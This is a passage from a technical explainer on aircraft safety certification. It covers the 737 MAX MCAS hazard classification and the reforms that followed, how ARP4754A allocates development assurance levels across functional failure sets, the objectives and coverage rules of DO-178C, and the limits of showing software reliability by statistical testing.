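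Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was therefore wrong about more than timing. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column and trimmed within seconds. But the crew of the earlier flight took minutes to recognize the continuing movement as a fault it had a procedure for, and the crew that crashed never did. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators as calling Boeing's assumptions "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major". The investigators also criticized Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS.

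### Whether more rigor would have caught the error

The low classification may have allowed less careful work on the MCAS software. But even the most careful work might have reproduced the same mistake, because the mistake was in the requirements and in the assumptions about the crew.

Hampton and Daniels write that the major class required the software to meet development assurance level (DAL) C, the middle of five levels from A, the most rigorous, to E. They cite no certification record, and the NTSB's report doesn't give the level, so it remains unconfirmed. The flight control computer that hosted MCAS also ran other functions. If any of them had a more severe class, the software it shared with MCAS could have needed to meet a higher level.

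According to Hampton and Daniels, level C did not call for a detailed analysis of individual component failures, so nobody considered a failed sensor. They say nobody considered repeated activation either, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had considered it and dismissed it because of its assumptions about the pilots.

The classification clearly weakened the requirements for the system as a whole. The NTSB explains that once Boeing had classified the hazard as major, it had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Those requirements allowed a single sensor. There is much less evidence that the classification led to careless programming.

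The recorded behavior of MCAS on the accident flights suggests that the fault was in the requirements instead. MCAS activated when the reading passed its threshold, moved the stabilizer for nine or ten seconds, and activated again about five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming, as Boeing had designed it to do. A programmer working at any level of rigor could have confirmed that the code matched the requirements and still delivered the same function.

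The MAX also had a software error that more rigorous checking against the requirements might have caught. Boeing intended every MAX to alert the pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. While fixing another problem, a supplier accidentally made the alert work only on airplanes with an optional display, and Boeing's tests of the fix missed the error. According to Hampton and Daniels, it affected more than 80 percent of the fleet, including both airplanes that crashed.

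The record therefore suggests that more rigor on the MCAS software alone would probably not have prevented the crashes, though more rigor elsewhere might have helped. A higher classification would have brought a stronger design and closer examination of the requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to safer design changes, and that a formal FAA review of this new use of the stabilizer would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. These are expert judgments about events that did not happen, but they are based on two weeks spent with Boeing's certification records.

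Such scrutiny would have had to start with the assumptions, because they determined the class, which set the level of scrutiny. Boeing kept them in coordination sheets outside the database it used to manage requirements. The team saw no clear process for checking whether the assumptions still held when the design changed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out the details of the assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

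### How Boeing and the FAA defended the process

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Seven weeks later Boeing was still arguing to the FAA that appropriate crew action would save the airplane. Boeing defended its analysis mainly by saying it had followed the rules. The NTSB agreed that the four assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, so it directed its recommendations at the FAA and asked for a check of other manufacturers' airplanes too.

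Boeing's engineers also did not consider MCAS new, because a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review rejected this argument because the two versions differed in important ways. But it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a change to an existing airplane. This limited the assessment to the changes and the areas they affected, and the angle-of-attack sensors had not changed.

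The most favorable review was the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the US transportation secretary had appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. It called the process "rigorous, robust" and effective, but recommended improvements. The experts the panel interviewed agreed that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have led to more scrutiny or a safer airplane.

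The committee supported its verdict partly with the fall in the US passenger fatality rate, from 80.9 per 100 million boardings in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That is good evidence about the system as a whole but weak evidence about the MAX, because both airplanes that crashed belonged to foreign airlines. The committee described its work as collaborative, with no mandate to find fault, and its interviewees included Boeing and FAA staff who had worked on the certification.

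The committee's opinion about a new type certificate may still be correct. A full certification would have covered more of the airplane, but Boeing could have used the same assumptions about pilots and reached the same classification. The committee wanted more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the airplane, which is close to what the international team recommended.

Following the rules is also a weaker defense if the regulator lacked information. In January 2021 the US Justice Department fined Boeing $243.6 million over a conspiracy to defraud the FAA. The department said Boeing employees had concealed material information about how the airplane operated.

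### What changed

The first changes were to the airplane. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight control software before the 737 MAX could return to service. The new MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. The pilots no longer have to respond within seconds to keep control.

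Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Hampton and Daniels list several of its provisions, including an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and penalties for managers who interfere with employees working on the FAA's behalf. The act also ended bonuses for FAA staff who met manufacturers' certification schedules. The provision most relevant to the MCAS classification calls for documenting failure modes and pilot response times.

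An advisory group had recommended new rules and guidance for section 25.1309 by the early 2000s, but the FAA did not publish its revision until August 2024. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry because the delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance". The revision added a hazardous class, but that alone would not have moved MCAS out of the major class.

Paragraph 5.3.5 of AC 25.1309-1B requires applicants to verify any crew action they rely on. This addresses the original mistake more directly, but it is not entirely new. The previous rule already required applicants to consider the warnings the crew would receive and the corrective action the crew would have to take, and Boeing's analysis passed under that rule. The effect of the new wording will depend on what regulators accept as verification. Manufacturers had no standard way to check how pilots recognize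 and respond to failures, so in 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tested methods for doing so and write them into its rules.

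## How levels are assigned to functions, systems and items

After a manufacturer and its regulator agree on severity classes, engineers convert each class into a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously a team must look for its own mistakes. They assign levels first to the aircraft's functions, then to its systems, and finally to individual programs and chips. They may lower some levels at the later steps, because a well-designed system can survive a mistake in one of its parts. Most of the rules concern how far a level may drop and what the manufacturer must show first.

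### The direct rule

Before engineers take the design into account, the level depends only on the worst failure condition that an error in the function or item could cause.

| Worst failure condition | Level |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A |
| Hazardous | B |
| Major | C |
| Minor | D |
| No safety effect | E |

Each function has a function development assurance level (FDAL) and each item has an item development assurance level (IDAL), ranging from A, which requires the most work, to E, which requires none. The failure conditions for slowing the aircraft on the ground ranged from minor to catastrophic, and the most severe one determines the level, so that function needs level A.

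In a comment printed in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), the equipment maker Thales Avionics stressed that a level is assigned to a function or an item, never to a failure condition. Engineers can set an item's level only after reviewing every failure condition to which it contributes, because one catastrophic condition outweighs any number of minor ones. The resulting level is a minimum that developers may exceed.

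In the same consultation, GE Aviation worried about attempts to apply levels to simple mechanical systems, which manufacturers had long certified successfully by other means. EASA replied that testing and analysis can fully assure some components, such as servo valves. It accepts that such components may provide confidence equivalent to level A if the developer has validated and verified the design. Levels therefore matter mostly for software, complex electronics and the systems that contain them.

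Developers assigned "design assurance levels" to items before the 2010 edition of the standard, ARP4754A. That edition renamed these levels and added separate ones for functions, which extended the idea to whole systems and the aircraft. According to a 2008 account by Beland, the standard's drafters said that earlier levels had not always been based on rigorous analysis. The 2010 rules base any reduction in level on an analysis of which errors would have to occur together.

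The rules below are from the 2010 edition, ARP4754A, on which the published research and the regulatory disputes are based. *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a guide from the aviation consultancy Afuzion, lists changes to level assignment among the main updates in the 2023 edition.

### Functional failure sets

To lower a level, engineers need to know which errors would have to coincide to cause a failure condition. They list these combinations as functional failure sets. Each set consists of functions or items, called members, whose joint failure or error leads to the failure condition. If any member were removed, the remaining members would not be enough to cause it.

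An aircraft might have a primary brake computer and a backup, either of which can stop it. If both stop working without warning, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. The programs on the two computers form a set with two members. A group that also included the cabin lighting would not be a set, because failure of the two programs is enough to cause the overrun.

Engineers can identify functional failure sets from a fault tree. In *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* (2015), Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues equated these sets with minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the unwanted event at the top of the tree. Each set takes the level of its failure condition, so the two brake programs form a level A set.

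The sets for errors can differ from the sets for broken parts. Suppose the primary computer has two processors that run the same program and shut the computer down if their answers differ. This prevents one broken processor from sending a wrong command to the brakes, but it doesn't catch a mistake in the program, which makes both processors calculate the same wrong answer. The program is therefore a set by itself for wrong commands, even though the hardware meets the rule against catastrophic single failures.

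### How far a level may drop

The only member of a set must have the set's full level. If a set has several members that are independent of one another, the developer can either keep one at the full level and lower the others by at most two levels, or lower two members by one level and the others by at most two.

| Failure condition | One member at the full level | Two members one level lower | Minimum for all other members |
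| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A | B and B | C |
| Hazardous | B | C and C | D |
| Major | C | D and D | E |

For a catastrophic failure condition that requires three simultaneous errors, the developer could assign levels A, C and C to the three members. With four members, B, B, C and C would also be acceptable. Adding members does not permit a level below C, even if ten errors would have to coincide.

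Losing both of the two brake programs would be catastrophic, so the developer can assign level A to one and C to the other, or B to both. Assigning C to both would not be enough, nor would assigning A to one and D to the other.

A member must also meet the requirements of every other set it belongs to, including any in which it is the only member. If a wrong command from the primary program is enough to make the aircraft swerve off the runway at high speed, the primary must be at A, whatever the backup can do. This rules out assigning B to both programs, but the backup can still be at C, since A and C satisfy the set for the loss of both.

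But the backup also needs level A if an error could make it apply the brakes during takeoff when the aircraft is already too fast to stop. A backup usually protects against the loss of a function much better than against an unwanted action, because it can take over from a computer that has stopped responding but may be unable to override one that is sending wrong commands. The designer could add an independent device that blocks brake commands during takeoff. An error in the backup would then be catastrophic only if the device also had an error, and the two would form a new set in which levels could drop.

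Engineers also have to avoid taking the same reduction twice. Suppose they put the primary and the backup at B, and then build the primary from two independent programs, either of which can do its job. One of those two programs has to stay at B. The catastrophic loss now requires errors in three programs, so the three form one level A set, which must have either one member at A or two at B. Dropping both of the primary's programs to C, as engineers could for a hazardous failure condition, would leave only the backup at B.

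### Functional and item development independence

These reductions are justified only if no single mistake can affect several members of the set. A mistake that does is called a common-mode error, and it can cause by itself a failure that appeared to require two mistakes. ARP4754A distinguishes two kinds of independence, according to where the shared mistake could arise.

Functional independence concerns requirements. If the requirements for both brake programs state that the brakes must stay released until the wheels spin, both may fail to brake on a flooded runway, even if two separate teams wrote the code carefully. The designer could avoid this by having the backup respond directly to the pilots' pedal pressure, whether or not the wheels are spinning.

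Item development independence concerns how items are designed and built. Two programs with different requirements can still share a faulty library, or a compiler that mistranslates the same instruction in both. Different teams, tools and processors reduce this risk.

The contents list in *ARP-4754A ==> Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems (2010)*, an online summary of the standard, shows a separate case for each combination of the two kinds of independence.

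| Functional independence | Item development independence | Levels of the functions | Levels of the items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | May drop | May drop |
| Yes | No | May drop | Full level for what the items share |
| No | Yes | Full level | May drop |
| No | No | Full level | Full level |

The third row applies when two teams write separate programs from the same requirements. A mistake in the requirements would affect both programs, so the work on the requirements stays at level A, but each program may be at level B. The avionics maker Garmin described this arrangement in its comments to EASA, saying that items may have lower levels as long as the development of the function matches the severity of the failure condition.

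Garmin also quoted the rule's requirement that, for a catastrophic failure condition, the process that establishes the members' independence must remain at level A. If the two brake programs are each at level B, neither has had level A work, and the case for the design depends heavily on their not sharing a mistake.

### How engineers check for common-mode errors

Engineers test claims of independence through common-mode analysis. They take members that must not fail together and search for anything that could affect more than one of them, such as a shared requirement, tool, component type or power supply. The analysis starts during design and continues after the equipment is built, because some shared features, such as the supplier, production batch or place of installation, become known only then.

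Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, automated the early part of this analysis, following the guidelines of ARP4761A. Their software extracts every pair of component failures that appear in the same minimal cut set of a system, then ranks the pairs by the size of the smallest set that contains them. If that set has two members, a shared failure would create a single point of failure, so the designers must address it. Lanzani and colleagues recommend a remedy if the set has three members and see no immediate danger if it has four or more.

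This ranking is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it can understate a common-mode error. When three computers run the same program, the failure of any two looks tolerable because the third remains, but a mistake in the program affects all three.

Lanzani and colleagues also check whether two components do the same job, depend on the same resource, and fail in the same way. They consider it reasonable to assume that no shared internal fault would silence one component and make another give wrong values. That may hold for most broken parts, but the assumption is weaker for software, because the same arithmetic error could shut down a computer that checks for it and go unnoticed in one that doesn't. Lanzani and colleagues present their checks as early indications, not as proof of compliance.

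They note that industry does not assign probabilities to common modes, because finding a credible figure is impractical. A common-mode analysis therefore produces a judgment that the members are independent enough, and that judgment may change. Sorokos (2017) points out in *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels* that the developer needs a new allocation if the analysis invalidates an assumption of independence. Late in a program, that could mean repeating much of the work on a finished item at a higher level.

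### Functions that protect against fire and other external events

Some functions matter only when something else has gone wrong. If the fire extinguishing system in a cargo hold stops working, the flight continues normally but with less protection. If a fire then breaks out, the result may be catastrophic.

The rules for functional failure sets do not fit this case well. The fire is one of the two events that must coincide, but it is not something engineers develop, so it cannot have a level. Only the extinguishing function can have one, and under these rules it would have to be A. ARP4754A has a separate section on assigning function levels with credit for external events, which lets the applicant take into account that a fire is itself unlikely. This can justify a lower level for the extinguishing function.

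Such credit makes sense only for errors whose harm depends on there being a fire. An unwanted discharge, or a false warning that leads the crew to shut down a healthy engine, can endanger the aircraft on any flight, so the direct rule should apply to both. The fire and the loss of protection must also be independent. If one electrical fault could start a fire and disable the extinguishers, the rarity of fires in general would not justify a lower level.

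The applicant also needs a defensible estimate of how often the event occurs. Boeing lacked one in its assessment of MCAS, where it used a figure of 10⁻³ that it took from a flight-testing guide.

### Finding the cheapest allocation

An item often belongs to several sets, and lowering its level in one may force another item's level up. The developer wants the combination that satisfies every set at the lowest cost. Sorokos and colleagues wrote this as an optimization problem, with the levels A to E as the numbers 4 to 0. If xᵢ is the level of item i and c(xᵢ) is the cost of developing it at that level, the task is to minimize

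c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)

For each functional failure set with level k, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- One member has a level of at least k, and all others have at least k − 2.
- Two members have a level of at least k − 1, and all others have at least k − 2.

A negative number counts as 0, or level E. A set with one member always needs level k. The formula assumes that the members are independent.

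They illustrated the problem with four items and the following costs:

| Level | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 50 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

In the version in Sorokos's thesis, the four sets {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are all at level A and belong to different functions. If they all led to the same failure condition, an engineer would delete {1, 2}, because item 1 alone is enough to cause it, and {2, 3, 4}, because items 2 and 3 together are enough.

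Item 1 forms a set by itself, so it must be at A. In {1, 2}, item 1 already has the full level, so item 2 may drop to C. In {2, 3}, item 2 is at C, so item 3 must be at A. In {2, 3, 4}, item 3 has the full level, so item 4 may be at C. The total is 50 + 20 + 50 + 20 = 140.

Swapping the levels of items 2 and 3 gives the same total. Putting both at B would raise the total to 150, because two items at B cost 80, while one at A and one at C cost 70. No allowed combination costs less than 140.

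The result depends on the invented costs. Two items at B are cheaper than one at A and one at C whenever B costs less than 35, the average of the costs of A and C. If B cost 30 and the other costs stayed the same, the best allocation would be A, B, B and C, for a total of 130. Sorokos reports that another research group, working on a similar problem for cars, preferred to show developers every solution not made redundant by another, because there was no established cost model.

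Sorokos and colleagues built the step-by-step reasoning above into their software as a shortcut. When only one member of a set is still undecided, the software gives it the lowest level allowed. They state that this can remove choices without losing the best solution under certain conditions, one of which is that the sets form a chain, with each sharing a member with the next.

Those conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the fourth set is {2, 4} instead of {2, 3, 4}. The chain still holds, and the shortcut still puts item 2 at C. Items 3 and 4 must then both be at A, for a total cost of 170. Putting item 2 at A and items 3 and 4 at C would cost 140. The shortcut can therefore produce an allocation that obeys the rules but costs more than necessary.

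### The wheel-brake study

Sorokos and colleagues tested their method on a wheel brake system adapted from the worked example in ARP4761. A brake control unit sends commands to two hydraulic lines, a green one for normal use and a blue one as the alternate. Each line has a pump and valves, and a selector valve switches between the two lines.

They used a safety analysis tool called HiP-HOPS. The user describes how each component can fail and how it responds to faults in its inputs, and the tool then builds the fault trees and finds the minimal cut sets. It found 15 in this case. Three contained a single component each (the control unit, the power supply and the selector valve), and the other 12 were pairs.

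The researchers assigned level A to every set. Each pair could then be A and C, C and A, or B and B, so the twelve pairs had 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations. The costs were the same as in the small example, except that level D cost 10 instead of 5, which made no difference because nothing could be assigned a level below C.

They used tabu search to avoid checking every combination. The program starts with a random allocation that satisfies the rules, generates several variations and moves to the cheapest. It keeps a list of recent allocations and normally does not revisit them, so it is less likely to keep returning to a solution only slightly better than its neighbors.

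In his thesis, Sorokos ran the search 100 times. Every run found an allocation with the same total cost, which an exhaustive check confirmed was the minimum. A run took 0.85 seconds on average and usually reached the minimum within a few milliseconds, while the exhaustive check took about 15 minutes. This is good evidence that the search works on a small system, though Sorokos acknowledges that larger systems could take months to check exhaustively.

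Nine of the 12 pairs match each of the three members on the blue line with each of the three on the green line, so if any blue member is at C, all three green members must be at A. The lowest-cost solution therefore puts one whole line at A and the other at C, which costs 210, compared with 240 for putting all six members at B. In the published result, the green line has the lower level.

The study shows less about how a manufacturer would assign levels to real brakes. Most of the components are pumps, valves and similar hardware, and EASA accepts testing and analysis in place of a level for many such parts. The three single-member sets would also be unacceptable if losing the brakes were really catastrophic, because no single failure may have that effect, and developing a selector valve to Level A does not prevent it from jamming. The researchers acknowledged that the real level might be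 lower, and chose A to maximize the number of possible combinations.

They also claim that HiP-HOPS handles independence because the model can include common causes, such as a shared power supply or a fire. But the model includes only the causes someone has entered. Two programs written from the same mistaken requirement would appear as separate components unless an engineer had already suspected the connection. Engineers therefore still need to do a common-mode analysis, whose results the tool can then apply.

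### DALculus

Four years earlier, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin of ONERA, a French aerospace research center, had published *DALculus*, which presents a mathematical theory of the allocation rules and a tool based on it. Safety specialists can use the tool to check an allocation they have already made or find a better one.

Sorokos describes how the tool takes a finished list of minimal cut sets, turns the rules into constraints on whole numbers, and passes these to general-purpose solvers. It does not build the fault trees itself. The tool allocated levels within milliseconds for both abstract and industrial examples. It compares well with tabu search, which usually finds a good answer but does not prove that no better one exists.

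DALculus also handles independence more directly, by adding constraints on which items must be independent. According to Sorokos, DALculus concludes that a set leading to a catastrophic failure condition should contain at least three mutually independent items. He could not see how it derived this from the standard. His doubt seems justified, since the passage Garmin quoted from ARP4754A allows reductions for "two or more" independently developed functions or items.

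ONERA's DalCulator tool can also assign shared resources so that losing one of them does not cause the failure condition. Lanzani and colleagues give the example of three satellite navigation units, where a problem occurs only if all three units' outputs fail. The tool calculates that two shared resources are enough, one for the first unit and one for the other two.

All of these programs take the rules as given, so they can find the cheapest allocation that complies, but they provide no evidence that a compliant allocation is safe enough.

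### Whether a level is a safety objective

EASA tried to make the link between severity and levels more prominent in its guidance for large airplanes. It proposed adding a row for development assurance levels to the table of severity classes and allowed probabilities, and text stating the direct rule. Sixteen organizations and individuals submitted 58 comments.

Airbus objected that assigning a level "is not a Safety Objective" and called the idea brand new. It agreed that development rigor should match the severity of the failure condition and that ARP4754A describes how to achieve this, but it wanted the levels to remain part of the method for showing compliance. This matters because a manufacturer can propose another method of compliance, but must meet a safety objective whichever method it uses.

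EASA replied that for design errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A, which the manufacturer has to reach. The probability targets do not cover design errors, so without a required level the regulation would set few specific requirements for them. EASA also noted that its proposed table heading was consistent with existing FAA guidance for small airplanes, so the idea seems less new than Airbus suggested.

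Thales and Textron Aviation feared that a table showing only "catastrophic: A" would make readers think the combination of B and B was no longer allowed. Textron added that the regulation itself did not mention levels, and asked EASA to change the regulation first if it wanted to require them.

One commenter, identified only as UoY, strongly supported the proposal. The commenter wrote that many organizations read the rules as setting only a probability target. When they discover that they must also work to a level, they ask how much that work contributes to the target and try to convert the level into a probability. The commenter had seen this happen several times and called it "theoretically and practically incorrect".

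EASA withdrew the table row and the text on the direct rule because it decided the change was too controversial for a routine update. It adopted wording based on suggestions from Airbus and Thales, under which the level should match the severity of the failure conditions and the applicant can take credit for the system's architecture. In practice, this is close to what Airbus wanted, although EASA never agreed that levels were only a method.

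### Whether two developments at level B are worth one at level A

Under the rules, two items developed at level B can replace one developed at level A, but the rules include no calculation showing that the two options are equally safe. The main argument for the substitution is that a single mistake in either item should then be unable to cause the catastrophe, because both items would need to contain dangerous errors that take effect at the same time. Even very rigorous development can miss an error, and a second item may keep the aircraft safe when that happens.

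Invented figures show how much this depends on independence. Suppose a level B development leaves a dangerous error one time in 100, and a level A development one time in 1,000. If two level B developments are fully independent, both will contain such an error about one time in 10,000, a tenth of the rate for a single level A development. But if the two teams make the same dangerous mistake one time in 500, the pair's rate is about twice that of the single level A development. Nobody has reliable values for these figures, and the UoY commenter's warning applies to using them in a real assessment.

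Syiad Al-Duri, another commenter on EASA's proposal, raised the problem of identical systems that all contain the same development error. Under the standard, identical systems do not qualify for a reduction. The developer must show that the members are independent, and must do so at level A if the failure condition is catastrophic. The developer must also assign level A to any item whose error would be catastrophic by itself.

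These conditions address the objection about identical copies, but not the harder objection that different items can still contain similar mistakes. Two competent teams may misunderstand the same difficult requirement or overlook the same rare situation. Engineers recognize the danger of common-mode failure in software but have no agreed best way to guard against it. It is much harder to show that programmers did not think alike than to document that a team used different programmers and tools.

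The car industry allows lower levels for the members than aviation does. Sorokos compared the aviation rules with those of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which also has five levels. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the automotive rule requires the members' levels to add up to the level of the hazard, so two members at 2 are enough for a hazard at 4. Aviation requires two members at 3, or one at 4 and one at 2. The difference suggests that both industries set their rules by judgment.

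A developer who doubts that two items are independent has some reason to assign them levels A and C rather than B and B, even where the rules allow either. If the independence claim is wrong, one item will still have had the full level of scrutiny, whereas with B and B neither will. Sorokos and colleagues' cost calculations leave out this difference because their formula treats every allocation that satisfies the rules as equally safe.

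## What each level requires, and the evidence that it reduces errors

Whether a pair of items is assigned levels A and C or levels B and B matters only if the levels differ in the mistakes they catch. DO-178C, the software standard, specifies the objectives a developer must meet at each level, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements. But there is little evidence on whether programs developed at higher levels contain fewer dangerous errors.

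### Software objectives from A to E

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independent verification | Code coverage that tests must reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement coverage |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Where an objective requires independent verification, someone other than the author must check the requirement or code. This differs from independence between members of a functional failure set, which concerns mistakes that two items share.

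The largest step is from D to C. At level D, the developer tests the finished program against its high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do. At level C, the developer must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and check the design and the source code against them.

Level B adds only seven objectives to level C. One is decision coverage, and the others concern whether the requirements, design and code can be verified, and whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the program. Level A adds the strictest form of coverage and a check of any machine instructions that don't trace back to the source code. The bigger difference is that level A requires independent verification for 12 more objectives than level B.

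Developers also keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that nobody implemented or code that serves no requirement.

### What the coverage rules demand

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program contains this instruction:

*If (the wheels are spinning OR there is weight on the wheels) AND the lever is armed, deploy the spoilers.*

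Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. A single test in which the spoilers deploy is enough here. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the whole condition is false, so that the spoilers stay locked.

Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show, in addition, that each input can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Lever armed | Spoilers deploy |
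| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the wheels are spinning, tests 2 and 3 only in whether there is weight on the wheels, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. The result changes within each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. A condition with ten separate inputs needs at least 11 tests for this kind of coverage, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

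The stricter rule catches mistakes that the weaker ones can miss. If the programmer typed AND instead of OR, one test with all three inputs at "yes" and another with all three at "no" would satisfy decision coverage and still give the right results. Test 1 would expose the mistake, because the spoilers would stay locked.

But developers derive the tests from the requirements, so coverage is little evidence that the requirements are right. Suppose the requirement had included only wheel spin and the lever, as in the flooded runway example. Three tests would then achieve full coverage at level A, and the program would pass all of them despite the flaw.

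### Hardware and whole systems

DO-254 applies a similar approach to electronic hardware. It treats a device as simple if testing can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions, and a simple device needs less documentation. For complex hardware at levels A and B, the developer must do further analysis, such as tracing which circuits could cause the failure condition and checking that the tests exercise them.

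ARP4754A sets objectives for the work done before anyone writes software or designs a chip. At levels A and B, someone other than the author of the requirements must help validate them. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016) lists the processes a supplier should have, including managing and validating requirements, controlling changes, reporting problems and auditing whether people follow those processes.

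They also point out that requirements can go unchecked when one company hands work to another. A manufacturer may give a supplier a specification too general to program from, so the supplier has to break it down into detailed requirements. ARP4754A covers that work, but the companies may assume that the supplier only has to follow DO-178C. Programmers may then start to rely on the detailed requirements before anyone has checked them properly.

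### Why a level is not a failure rate

Level A and the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour both apply to catastrophic failure conditions. However, DO-178C contains no guarantee that level A software meets that limit, and testing could not confirm that it does.

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

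e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours

Testing to 95 percent confidence would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers 340 years. Reaching 99 percent confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing. One failure during the test would raise the time needed for 95 percent confidence to 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody changed the program.

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that the usual statistical methods require an infeasible amount of testing. They also examined two possible ways around the problem and rejected both.

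One is a reliability growth model, which predicts future reliability from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers fix mistakes. Suppose the average gap starts at one hour and doubles with each fix. After 30 fixes it exceeds a billion hours, but the testing up to that point has also taken about a billion hours. The team could stop after ten fixes and extrapolate, but it would then be assuming that each of the next 20 fixes would also double the gap.

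The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. Testers with a thousand computers could show in under two weeks that one version fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If two such versions fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. But Butler and Finelli doubted that versions fail independently, and confirming directly that joint failures are this rare would again take billions of hours of testing. The rule that lets two level B items replace one level A item has the same problem.

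Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical requirements. They argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. Its explanation, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. It also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

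### The service record

The best evidence for the aviation approach is that software approved under it has rarely caused a crash. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach seemed to work, although some incidents had been alarming. DeSalvo and Fogarty also count it as evidence for DO-178 that software generally does what its designers intended. The MCAS software appears to have done what its designers intended too.

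Even a perfect service record would fall well short of showing that a program meets the numerical limit. A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 60 million hours in 20 years. If a program never fails in that time, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit for catastrophic failures. Backup systems and pilots also prevent many software failures from becoming accidents, so software may fail at a higher rate even when the accident record is good.

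The overall record also does not show that level A produces better software than level C. Counting known errors would not settle this, because programs at different levels do different jobs and often come from different teams. Developers also look harder for errors at level A, so they may find more even if fewer remain.

Direct comparisons between levels are rare. In 2001, Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported on a British examination of software for the C-130J, a military transport airplane. Analysts used tools to inspect code that had already been through DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, and found no clear difference in the remaining anomalies between levels A and B. This is evidence against the idea that the extra work at level A removes many more mistakes. But most anomalies in code are harmless, so two levels with similar totals could still differ in how many dangerous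 ones they contain. The result also doesn't show whether the larger step from D to C reduces errors.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two similar aerospace projects. One team worked in short cycles, with independent testers and staff who dealt with the certification authority. The other team completed each stage before starting the next. The project with short cycles had less than half the other's defect density and still met the level A objectives.

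The comparison covers only two projects, so differences in staff or difficulty could explain much of the gap. But if the working method can have an effect this large, researchers would need to control for it before attributing a difference in defects to the level.

### Where dangerous errors come from

The FAA sponsored DeSalvo and Fogarty's study to find out how requirements go wrong in complex digital systems. Both worked for Boeing and had access to its problem reports and engineers. They first looked for accidents and incidents in which faulty requirements might have played a part. They kept one of seven candidates and rejected the others, mostly because the lessons would have been hard to apply to digital avionics. They also reviewed 46 FAA airworthiness directives on software in Boeing aircraft.

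They ended up with eight scenarios, drawn largely from interviews, flight tests and problem reports. To look beyond these cases, they sent a questionnaire to ten Boeing specialists, each with more than 20 years in the industry, asking why requirements errors kept occurring. Seven Boeing specialists and three from elsewhere in the industry answered a second questionnaire about possible remedies.

The study identified four root causes:

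- Requirements were incomplete, incorrect or missing.
- Developers implemented a correct requirement incorrectly.
- Engineers did not fully analyze how a change would affect other systems.
- The plans for managing or testing the work were inadequate.

The incident they kept involved a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that took off from Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the flight controls contained several accelerometers. One had failed earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. Restarting the unit masked that failure, so when a second accelerometer failed, the software began using the first one again.

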